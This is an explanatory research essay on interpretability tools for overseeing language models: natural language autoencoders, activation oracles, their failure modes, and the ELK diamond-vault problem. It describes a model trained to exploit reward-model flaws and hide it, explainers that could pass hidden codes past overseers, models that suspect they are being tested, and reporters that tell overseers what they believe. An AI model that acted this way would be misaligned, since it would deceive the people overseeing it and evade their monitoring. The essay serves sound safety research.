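Suppose one mechanic listens to an engine and writes a note about it. A second mechanic, who hasn't heard the engine, has to imitate the sound from the note alone. The manager can score the pair by comparing the imitation with a recording of the engine, even if nobody in the garage knows what is wrong with the car. If the pair practise long enough, the notes should come to contain whatever the second mechanic needs to imitate the sound.

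Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, trains an explainer in this way. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the target that receives an activation in place of one token's embedding. A fixed prompt asks it for four or five snippets of text describing the activation. The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the text, and a simple learned formula turns its last internal state into a guess at the original activation. Training tries to make the average error small:

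$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is a text that the verbalizer $AV$ writes about it. $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. This is the first term of the sparse autoencoder's loss, with a text in place of the list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

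$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training begins with a warm start, because untrained copies write nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, reads passages that break off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next token. For a passage that stops partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", the first feature Opus lists is that the dynasty's name needs completing. The verbalizer then learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses at what the target might be representing.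 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer is rewarded for writing descriptions that let the reconstructor closely reproduce the original activation, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

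Free text captured the planted concept much better than the sparse autoencoder, which missed it. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws supposedly shared by all reward models, which are the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea behind them. A natural language autoencoder, also trained on general text, described the habits as known reward-model biases. Free text can express a rare concept by combining common words. The comparison is not quite even, because the verbalizer, the part that writes the descriptions, began as a copy of the model trained to exploit these flaws and so may already have learned the concept in that training.

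### What keeps the text in ordinary language

The loss does not require $z$ to be English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up, so the text was evidently useful to the reconstructor. It might have contained concepts that have no name or been a compact shorthand for familiar ones, and nobody could tell which by reading it.

Besides the warm start, a penalty keeps the text readable. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it, the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's choice of next tokens has moved from its choices just after the warm start. Write $AV_0$ for the verbalizer at that point and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. In the standard form of such a penalty, and with the reconstructor held fixed, the best possible verbalizer is

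$$AV^*(z \mid h) \;\propto\; AV_0(z \mid h)\, \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2}{\beta} \right)$$

So a description starts with the probability it had after the warm start and gains or loses according to how well it reconstructs. If a strange new phrase was a million times less likely than a conventional one after the warm start, it would need a squared error lower by about $14\beta$ to become as likely, since $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. The verbalizer can invent words, but each one has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset its low starting probability. Even then, the reader would not know what the word meant, and until somebody taught her, she could not tell a useful new term from a private code.

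The verbalizer could still describe an unfamiliar concept using familiar words. For the unevenness between cylinders, it might write a paragraph saying which cylinders differ, how faintly, and at what speed. This would be much better than "rough idle", but training seems to provide little reward for the extra detail. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, took descriptions from a released autoencoder and changed single claims, for example turning "trademark" into "copyright". This increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees on average, compared with about 24 degrees when the description was replaced with that of a different conversation. Šekrst and Geld give a general reason to expect this: a description can identify an activation without correctly saying what the activation does, and training rewards only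 the identification. A nearly right phrase therefore gets almost as much reward as the right one, and nearly right phrases are the easiest to find for a concept without a name.

Gong and colleagues have evidence that proposing the right phrase can be harder than recognising it. In their method, a model proposes candidate phrases and each one is then scored against the activation. Across five models, the method ranked the correct phrase in the top ten for 23% to 62% of test items. When they added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand, this rose to between 80% and 99%. The activation often contained enough information to recognise the phrase, but the model had not proposed it. Adding the phrase by hand is possible only if the concept already has one.

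Rewarding accuracy directly could make the problem worse. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward from a language-model judge that compares each claim with the source text and its likely continuations. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they now use it only briefly at the end. There it makes the checkable claims considerably more accurate. But the judge gives no reward for claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them, so the extra reward goes to statements an overseer could have verified by reading the transcript.

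### Tests for hidden codes

The reconstructor might also learn to use details of ordinary-looking text that a person would miss, such as an odd choice of synonym or the order of the points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much FVE fell. If the information is in the plain meaning, a paraphrase should preserve it. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictions caused a large drop, as did shortening the text to two or three sentences, but both rewrites also delete content, so these drops are poor evidence of a hidden code.

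Denamganaï ran a separate test on the released autoencoder, which reads the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The test measured how far rewriting an explanation moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median was 0.021 for paraphrases by a model outside the autoencoder. Shuffling individual words moved the reconstruction by 0.152, and Denamganaï concludes that any convention shared by the autoencoder's two models must concern word order. But word order also carries meaning in normal English, so shuffling should move the reconstruction somewhat even if the models share no such convention.

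More worryingly, about 5% of the rewrites caused a drop of more than 0.25, although an automated judge had found their meaning unchanged. A person could not identify these rewrites from the text. The paraphrasing model also came from the same family as the autoencoder, so the two may share some tendencies.

All of these tests check for codes in the wording. Suppose a verbalizer mentioned cooking whenever the target suspected a test. That mention would survive the paraphrase and the translation into French, and the reader would think the target was thinking about food.

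### What the text leaves out

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of this probably has ordinary causes. The descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't include every detail of a long context, and the reconstructor may fail to turn a good description into exact numbers. The rest could include concepts that the verbalizer has no words for, but FVE can't distinguish between these causes. Like the figure for dictionaries, FVE is also an average, so it can hide the loss of a rare concept.

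The explained part also does not measure how much the reader learns. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder on the same model, whose verbalizer saw 12 activations at once, reached about 0.8. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source. A verbalizer could therefore achieve most of a good score by repeating words the overseer can already see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also observe some quotation in their autoencoders, though it does not dominate.

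Further training can make the descriptions less informative. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All the scores rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique for a maths problem the model was solving, and worse at indicating when a book was written. They suggest that information that helps the reconstructor more crowds out information of little use to it. The training objective doesn't include the overseer's interests, so the descriptions could lose the facts she most wants.

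Sometimes the activation that the tool reads doesn't contain the information. In the audit of the model that exploited reward models, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced the relevant terms, but autoencoders trained on layers two-thirds of the way through did not. Changes to the target model can cause a similar problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions, with little loss of FVE. But that small loss may be exactly the information that fine-tuning added.

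Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in a model's activations can't be expressed in text that a person could follow. Their example is a model with a backdoor, which has been trained to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Such a model may be unable to say what the trigger is, even though other techniques can detect the trigger inside it. They are not sure that their tool would find safety-relevant information of this kind, but they report no sign of the problem in their audits so far.

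A trained explainer can sometimes answer a question that the model it explains cannot. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, a writer's native language, and the period of a book. For nearly all of 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen did better when it read an explainer's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the original text. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen could not report when asked directly, and the explainer put some of it into words. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better still from the text alone, so an overseer with access to Opus would have learned little from the descriptions.

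It is unclear how much of a model's processing is out of reach in this way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for directions in activation space that, averaged over many contexts, make a model more likely to say a particular word now or later. These directions make up only a small part of what the model represents. When they were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is fairly good news for an overseer because it suggests that the more deliberate reasoning depends on concepts the model could name. However, the method assigns one direction to each vocabulary item, so it would miss a concept that has no word, even if the model used that concept in its most careful reasoning.

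## Whether the report carries the target's knowledge or the explainer's

The garage's explainer could write "worn timing belt" from what it already knew about the make of car, without using the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether explainers built from language models do this. They call information *privileged* if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by reading its input or asking it questions. An overseer can get any other information without an interpretability tool, usually with less effort.

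### Answering from the text alone

One common test of explainers uses short snippets of text. The target processes a snippet such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the explainer must use the target's activations to complete "The official currency of". Its answer counts as correct if the right currency appears in the first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues added a baseline without activations, giving an ordinary copy of the model the snippet itself, followed by the same prompt.

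With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as both target and explainer, an explainer trained on LatentQA's questions and the baseline each averaged 0.64 across six kinds of question. Patchscopes, which involves no training, averaged 0.38. The trained explainer was better than the baseline at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming the country a dish comes from (0.45 against 0.58). With Ministral, another small model, the baseline averaged 0.68, the trained explainer 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27.

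This shows that the test can't be used to determine whether the explainer ignored the activations, because a model that already knows what money New Zealanders use only has to find out that the snippet is about New Zealand to answer.

Activations also preserve much of the text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model, on 8.8 million passages, to rebuild a passage from the target's activations. It reproduced a snippet almost word for word when given the activations for every token. With only one activation, it usually kept the sentence's general structure but lost the details. For example, a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. When they gave an ordinary Llama the full reconstructions along with the questions, Llama again averaged 0.64.

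In this shortcut, which researchers call *text inversion*, the explainer recovers the input from the activation and then answers from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that the shortcut could account for the scores, but they didn't show that explainers use it.

### Invented people

To tell the two sources of knowledge apart, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target had learned and the explainer hadn't. They invented 72 people and gave each a home country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They then trained the target on PersonaQA, a dataset of 500 biographies and interviews about each person, written by language models. In the test, the target reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the explainer, which has never seen the biographies, has to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

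In the simplest version, the facts about each person fit the name. Aziz, for example, comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. The trained explainer named the right country for 72% of people, but many of the answers can be guessed from the names. An ordinary Llama that saw only the text got 36% right, and would probably have done better if its wordier answers hadn't exceeded the 20-token limit.

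Another version shuffles the facts among the people, so that Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The explainer's score for countries fell to 3%, but it scored 94% when Li and colleagues marked its answers against the unshuffled facts. So even if the target had learned that Aziz comes from France, the explainer would almost always answer Pakistan. Strangely, it gave the stereotypical country more often in this version than when the target had learned that country.

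In the fantasy version, the people and their attributes are invented. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The trained explainer, Patchscopes and the text-only baseline all scored 0.00 on all six attributes, even though the target had learned many of these facts. When Li and colleagues had the target complete sentences about the people, its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music.

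The zeros have more than one possible cause. The explainer lacked the word "Zephyrball" as well as the fact, and would have had to assemble the word from fragments. This can't fully explain the zeros, because the trained explainer still scored between 0.00 and 0.08 on the shuffled version, which uses ordinary words. The activation may also have lacked the facts, because a model would not necessarily represent this person's favourite board game when it reads "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

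### Who had learned the facts

Li and colleagues then built a larger fantasy world of 200 people, with about ten possible answers per attribute so that a probe would have enough examples of each answer. The target learned about all 200 people. The explainer learned the biographies of 160 of them before it was trained to read activations, and the probe learned from the target's activations for 160 people. The test used the remaining 40. When Li and colleagues describe both models as having the knowledge, they mean that the explainer had learned this world's countries, dishes and games, although it had never read about the people in the test.

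Finally, they reversed the setup and had this explainer read an ordinary Llama, which had never encountered the fantasy world. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the six attributes, with the average in brackets.

| Who had learned the fantasy facts | Trained explainer | Patchscopes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Both target and explainer | 0.15–0.33 (0.24) | 0.18–0.47 (0.35) | 0.18–0.38 (0.25) |
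| Only the explainer | 0.12–0.45 (0.27) | 0.24–0.50 (0.37) | – |

A faithful explainer would score zero in the bottom row, because the activations contain no facts about these people. Both methods instead scored slightly higher there than in the row above. Removing the knowledge from the target did not lower their scores, so that knowledge probably contributed little to their correct answers.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Blind guessing among ten equally common answers scores 0.10. If some answers are more common than others, an explainer that has learned which ones can score higher without any information about the particular person. The top row comes from the smaller dataset, which had more possible answers, so part of the jump from 0.00 may reflect easier guessing in the lower rows. Li and colleagues describe the names in the bottom row as ones the explainer knew, so the two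 lower rows may not cover the same people.

The Patchscopes scores are inflated as well. The method copies the activation into each of the explainer's 32 layers in turn, collects 32 answers, and counts a success if any of them is right. If each answer has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the score is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

which is already 0.28 when $p$ is only 0.01. This probably explains the only good results on the shuffled version, where Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. When Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times, without any activations, it scored 0.19 on both. Patchscopes is also unstable. Running the same jobs in a different order moved its average on the standard test from 0.38 to 0.49.

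The probe did no better than the trained explainer. The probe has no knowledge of the world, though it too can learn which answers are common. Its average of 0.25 suggests that the activations encoded the facts only weakly, or that 160 people were too few to train a classifier with 4,096 inputs. The target had learned only 20% of the countries in this dataset, compared with at least 78% of every other attribute, so the explainers may sometimes have failed because the target had never learned the fact. But an explainer that finds no country in the activation should report none, and the one that answered "Pakistan" supplied a country from its own knowledge.

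### Facts that only the target had learned

In one of their tests, the explainer's output did reflect a little of the target's own knowledge. The target, trained on the shuffled facts, read a list of someone's attributes ending in "Their name is". The explainer had been trained on the unshuffled facts, so it had learned the same names but matched them to different attributes. When it read the target's last two layers, it produced part of the name the target had learned 14% of the time, but never the full name. This is an easy case, because by those layers the target is about to write the name itself.

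Karvonen and colleagues have better evidence. They rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and tested their activation oracles on it. None of the oracles had seen activations from a model that knew these people. On open models, the oracles gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. This is a small but real improvement over guessing, which would probably succeed about 3% to 5% of the time because often only three to five of the 100 people share an answer. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, reached 35%. They aren't sure why, but Haiku may have absorbed the facts differently, and they also trained its oracle by a somewhat different method.

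It is hard to say how well a perfect oracle would score. The open target models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. Their knowledge was apparently tied to one way of asking, and may barely have been present in the activations for a name alone. Oracles for two of the models scored higher than their targets on the yes-or-no questions.

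These results conflict with Li and colleagues' less than they seem to. Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled version, because they wanted words that were already in the models' training data. They showed that an oracle can sometimes report a new fact in familiar words, but didn't test whether it can report one that needs an unfamiliar word.

The secret-word test, on which the oracle scored 21%, is more convincing, because each of the 20 target models had its own secret. Suppose the oracle ignored the activations and named word $w$ with probability $q(w)$. It would do so with the same probabilities for every model, so its average success on the secrets $w_1$ to $w_{20}$ would be

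$$\frac{1}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} q(w_k) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{20}$$

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An oracle that guesses from its own knowledge can't average more than 5%, however much it knows. The other 16 percentage points must have come from the activations. The same trick would work in the garage: play one recording through several networks trained on different fleets of cars, and see whether the explainer's reports change with the network.

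To count as privileged, information must also be impossible to get by questioning the target. The targets refused direct requests for their secrets, but an overseer can also ask indirectly. The best method of questioning had the target continue a passage in the user's voice, beginning with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues compared this method with their oracles on secret words, on what a model had inferred about the user's gender, and on encoded instructions that a model followed without revealing them. The oracles did better in only two of the three comparisons, so for some secrets an overseer could have done as well without looking inside the model.

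### Vague answers and leading questions

People who have tried activation oracles on practical problems complain of answers that are made up or too vague to be proved wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Vagueness is a particular problem here because an explainer can write "the model is working through a maths problem" from the text alone.

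Bauer and colleagues partly blame the training questions taken from LatentQA. The answers to many of these questions are probably hard to find in the activations, so an explainer trained on them learns to guess. They replaced these questions by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first, but might be answerable from the activations. This discourages text inversion. The new questions raised the oracles' score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and several other changes brought it to 0.435. Even so, they call the gains in capability marginal. They report that the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, and that in many settings one can learn the same thing by reading the target's reasoning.

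Some of the oracles' bad reputation comes from how people scored them. Oracles built on the open model Qwen tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, so their accuracy on a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 0.50, no better than chance. When Bauer and colleagues ranked the cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "yes", the ranking scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is also chance. The oracle had picked up the information, but an overseer who read only its answers would have missed it.

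Hallucinations are easier to filter out when they are random. On the secret-word test, oracles that read a single token's activation gave the right word 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues asked for ten answers each time and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. The filter probably wouldn't have caught "Pakistan", because that answer came from a stable belief of the explainer's and would most likely have been repeated across the ten samples.

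An overseer can also put her own beliefs into the report. In another test by Li and colleagues, the target read the snippet about the New Zealand coin, and the researchers told the explainer that the official currency "must be" the shekel. The explainer agreed. When they suggested the forint but added that they weren't sure, it corrected them and named the New Zealand dollar. An overseer who asks a confident leading question may therefore hear her own guess repeated and mistake it for the target's knowledge.

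Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their natural language autoencoders have an advantage here because they describe an activation without needing a specific question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. For one such prompt, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker even before it reached the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious hint. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. This is a good example of a tool reporting something its overseers did not know and had not thought to ask about, although they could understand it at once.

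### Why a copy reads better than an outsider

In all these experiments except some with Ministral, the explainer began as a copy or close relative of the target, and that similarity matters. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the target with other models as explainers. They used labelled sparse autoencoder features to train several models to describe which inputs activate a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave the explainers whole activations, which were not part of the training. A description scored well if another model could use it to predict how strongly the direction would appear in new text.

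On a scale where 100 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 at explaining itself. Llama 3.1 70B, a much more capable model with about nine times as many parameters, scored 33.8 at explaining the 8B model, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. A copy of the 8B model with no training as an explainer scored 43.3 when given its best result from five settings, which was still higher than the trained 70B model's score.

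This advantage disappeared on features of the kind the explainers had trained on, where the small copy scored 45.1 by the same measure and the large outsider 45.2. It seems that a capable outsider can learn to read whatever people have labelled for it, but is worse at reading anything else. An overseer hoping to find unfamiliar concepts needs an explainer that can read features nobody has labelled.

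The copy's advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's. An older Llama of the same size scored 49.3 on the target's activations, almost as well as the target itself. The 70B model scored only 12.6, rising to 33.8 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Ministral did even worse when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained it to read Llama's activations. It scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six standard questions, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama explainer. Given activations from a snippet about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the dish's origin.

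A copy of the target also has an advantage that doesn't depend on reading activations. Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, then trained explainers to predict, from the text of the question alone, how its answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and a trained Llama 58.1%. The copy could do well because it shared the target's habits and would probably have fallen for the same hints. The explainer's own knowledge, which contaminated its reports in PersonaQA, was evidence about the target here because both models had the same knowledge.

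### An audit with a copied explainer

The audit of the model that exploited reward models depended on a copy of this kind. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned about the supposed flaws from synthetic documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences as common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as the taste for chocolate in recipes, but another was a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them.

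The autoencoder's training text included none of these documents, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Its weights began as a copy of the audited model's, which had already been trained on the documents, so it started with what that model had learned from them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, carry out the audit. Sonnet succeeded if it found that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. It could do this without seeing any training data, using only the autoencoder and conversation with the target. When Sonnet could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, it often found the Oxford paper almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder contributed the idea that connected the habits, but it did not uncover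 significantly more of the individual habits.

This idea could have reached the descriptions in two ways. The activation might represent both chocolate and the idea that reward models favour it. Or the activation might represent only chocolate, and the verbalizer might add the rest from information about the Oxford paper stored in its own weights. Some evidence supports the first explanation. The autoencoders for later layers often mentioned specific biases but not the reward-model idea. If they also started from the audited model's weights, they had the same stored information, and if that information were enough, they should have made the connection too. Earlier work also found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of the model and none in later layers.

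PersonaQA suggests a more direct test, in which the audited model's verbalizer would read an ordinary Haiku 3.5 as it recommends a chocolate dessert. If the description still mentions reward-model bias, that information comes from the verbalizer's own training.

For this audit, either source would have been acceptable. The verbalizer's memory came from the target, so even a report based only on memory would have revealed something the target had learned. But it would not show that the target was using that knowledge at the time. For example, some descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested. Recent language models have read a great deal about AI evaluations, so a verbalizer copied from one might recognise a benchmark's format and add the suspicion itself.

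Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this. On six sets of test prompts, they pushed the target's activations towards or away from the direction for "this is a test". The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned testing more often after a push towards that direction and less often after a push away. The prompts stayed the same, so the verbalizer can't have been responding to their format alone. The target's replies could have changed in ways that gave the verbalizer a hint, but this is still better evidence than rewriting the prompts to look more realistic would give, because rewriting changes the text as well as the activations.

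### What a copy cannot supply

An explainer that did not start as a copy of the target is liable to lose whatever the target knows and it does not, as the explainer lost Veloria and Zephyrball. An explainer that starts as a copy at first knows everything the target knows, so it has no such gap. Copying does not change what the overseer could learn from the target, because the overseer knows exactly as much as before.

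Suppose a copied explainer correctly reports that the target is thinking about Prismcourt, one of the invented sports in PersonaQA. The overseer has learned a name and can ask what it means. The copy may be able to tell her, because the biographies explain that people play Prismcourt on courts whose layout keeps changing. The central claim of the Oxford paper is even easier to understand, because an auditor only needs to know what reward models and biases are. In both cases the target learned the idea from English sentences, and a copy can put it back into English.

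No such sentences exist for a concept that the target developed without being taught it. A copy of the target would have the same internal pattern and would also lack a word for it. The garage's network has never learned any words, so a copy of it couldn't explain anything and would only turn engine sound into a number. Its explainer would have to be a different model, trained to translate the network's activations into English from examples that somebody had already labelled.

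## Training a reporter when the judge knows less than the model

The garage manager can mark a recording "belt worn" after a mechanic has opened the engine, but she can't label a fault that no mechanic can find. She has to hope that an explainer trained on easy cases will also be right about hard ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that it might be wrong about the hard cases even if all her labels are correct. Researchers now usually call this problem ELK, after the paper's title.

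### The vault and its diamond

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its core is a *predictor*, a network that receives camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system considers many plans and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera looks just as good as a plan that stops the thief.

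To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the trick, so its internal state presumably contains the information that the diamond is gone. The owner therefore attaches a *reporter*, a component that receives this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" She trains the reporter on examples from nights when she is sure of the answer.

Training could produce at least two quite different reporters. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and converts it into the owner's terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the predicted video, and works out what the owner would conclude from them. Here is how each would answer on four nights:

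| What happens | What the video shows | Owner's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Edges of a photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect recording | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

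Both reporters match every label, so both have zero training error, which gives no reason to prefer one over the other. They disagree only on the fourth night, the only night when the owner needs help.

Labelling more nights could make things worse. Suppose she labels 1,000 nights and, on five of them, misses a perfect recording and writes "yes". In general, if she makes this mistake on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the nights, the training errors are

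$$E_{\text{translator}} = \varepsilon, \qquad E_{\text{simulator}} = 0$$

If the judge makes mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume she makes none, since the two reporters are hard enough to separate even without mistakes.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. The predictor already has to work out what is going on, and the report treats it as plausible at first sight that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate what the predictor has worked out. But the aim was a method that would work however the predictor turned out to think. The report therefore uses a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails. One coherent situation is enough to defeat a method, even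 if it is unlikely. The counterexamples are therefore good evidence that nobody has a guarantee, but they give little information about how often things would go wrong in practice. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Three fixes and what defeats them

One natural idea is to *penalise complexity*. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how the owner thinks, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. So the owner could train the reporter to minimise

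$$E(\text{reporter}) + \lambda\, C(\text{reporter})$$

where $E$ is the error on labelled nights, $C$ measures how complicated the reporter is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have $E = 0$, so the simpler one wins. With a small predictor, that is probably the translator. But the simulator's complexity depends only on the owner, whereas the translator's grows with the distance between her concepts and the predictor's. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, the dictionary entry for "diamond" could be very long. The penalty could therefore work in every test on small predictors and then start to favour the simulator as predictors got larger.

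A *penalty on computation time* has a similar weakness, since a translator might have to look up a great many values in a predictor with ten trillion variables. However, the predictor has already done most of the reasoning, which the translator can reuse, while the simulator has to reason through the owner's picture of the world from scratch. The penalty favors the simulator only if that reasoning is fairly easy on the training nights. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than their others, because cleverly chosen, difficult training nights might give the translator a lasting advantage.

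The third idea is to *reward answers that depend on the predictor's state*. Two nights can have identical videos even though the diamond is safe on one and stolen on the other. The human simulator must give the same answer on both nights, while the translator's answers differ. So the owner could reward a reporter for changing its answers when the predictor's state changes, even if the video stays the same. Several people suggested versions of this in a competition for solutions that drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample that a reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that settles a random choice.

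For example, suppose the owner would think, after watching an ordinary video, that there was a 2% chance of a theft she couldn't see. The reporter could take some digits from the predictor's state and answer "gone" whenever they fell in the lowest 2% of their range. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state but would be unrelated to the real thefts. On the labelled nights, the owner is certain, so the reporter would still match every label.

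Some entrants proposed rewarding only *useful* variation in the reporter's answers, by training a second AI to use them for a task such as guessing the predictor's state. Arbitrary digits would be hard for the second AI to use. The reporter could still encode information in its choice of words, as in the hidden codes that researchers looked for in natural language autoencoders. If the owner allowed only "yes" and "no", the reporter could encode information in its answers to questions she can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center thought this last strategy needed a substantial further assumption about the world, and gave prizes to proposals that only this strategy could defeat.

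Better labels don't obviously solve the problem either. A trusted colleague could operate the vault, try to fool the owner, and then write the labels. A reporter that copied the owner's beliefs would get the labels wrong whenever the owner was fooled. But the colleague can use only tricks that a person could think of, so a reporter could match every label by checking for those tricks and otherwise reasoning as a person would. That reporter would fail when the vault's AI used a fact about transistors that no person knows.

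### Reasoning instead of looking

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a reporter can fail in the same way as the human simulator even if it is trying to find the right answer rather than to please the owner. This can happen if it works the answer out from the video instead of looking it up in the predictor. Human-level questions can teach it only roughly human-level reasoning, so it would not learn to answer harder ones. The human simulator is one example of a reporter that reasons for itself. On this reading, the owner needs a reporter with the right structure, and improving its motives would not be enough.

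The explainer that answered "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz from its own knowledge seems to have had this fault. Vague appeals to honesty don't help much here, because a reporter with this fault could be honest and still be wrong.

But making the reporter look at the predictor may not be enough. The same post mentions that a predictor may also represent what people think, and that this could be easier to translate into words than the truth. If the vault's predictor had to forecast whether the owner would call the police, it would need to represent her beliefs about the diamond. A reporter could then read those beliefs from the predictor's state and still answer "yes" on the fourth night.

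### Searching for truth without labels

If labels lead training towards what the judge believes, one could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this with *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. They took a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one ending in "No" ($x^-$). They ran both through a language model and collected the activations. They then subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Finally, they trained a probe $p$, which gives each text a probability of being true, to make this loss small on average:

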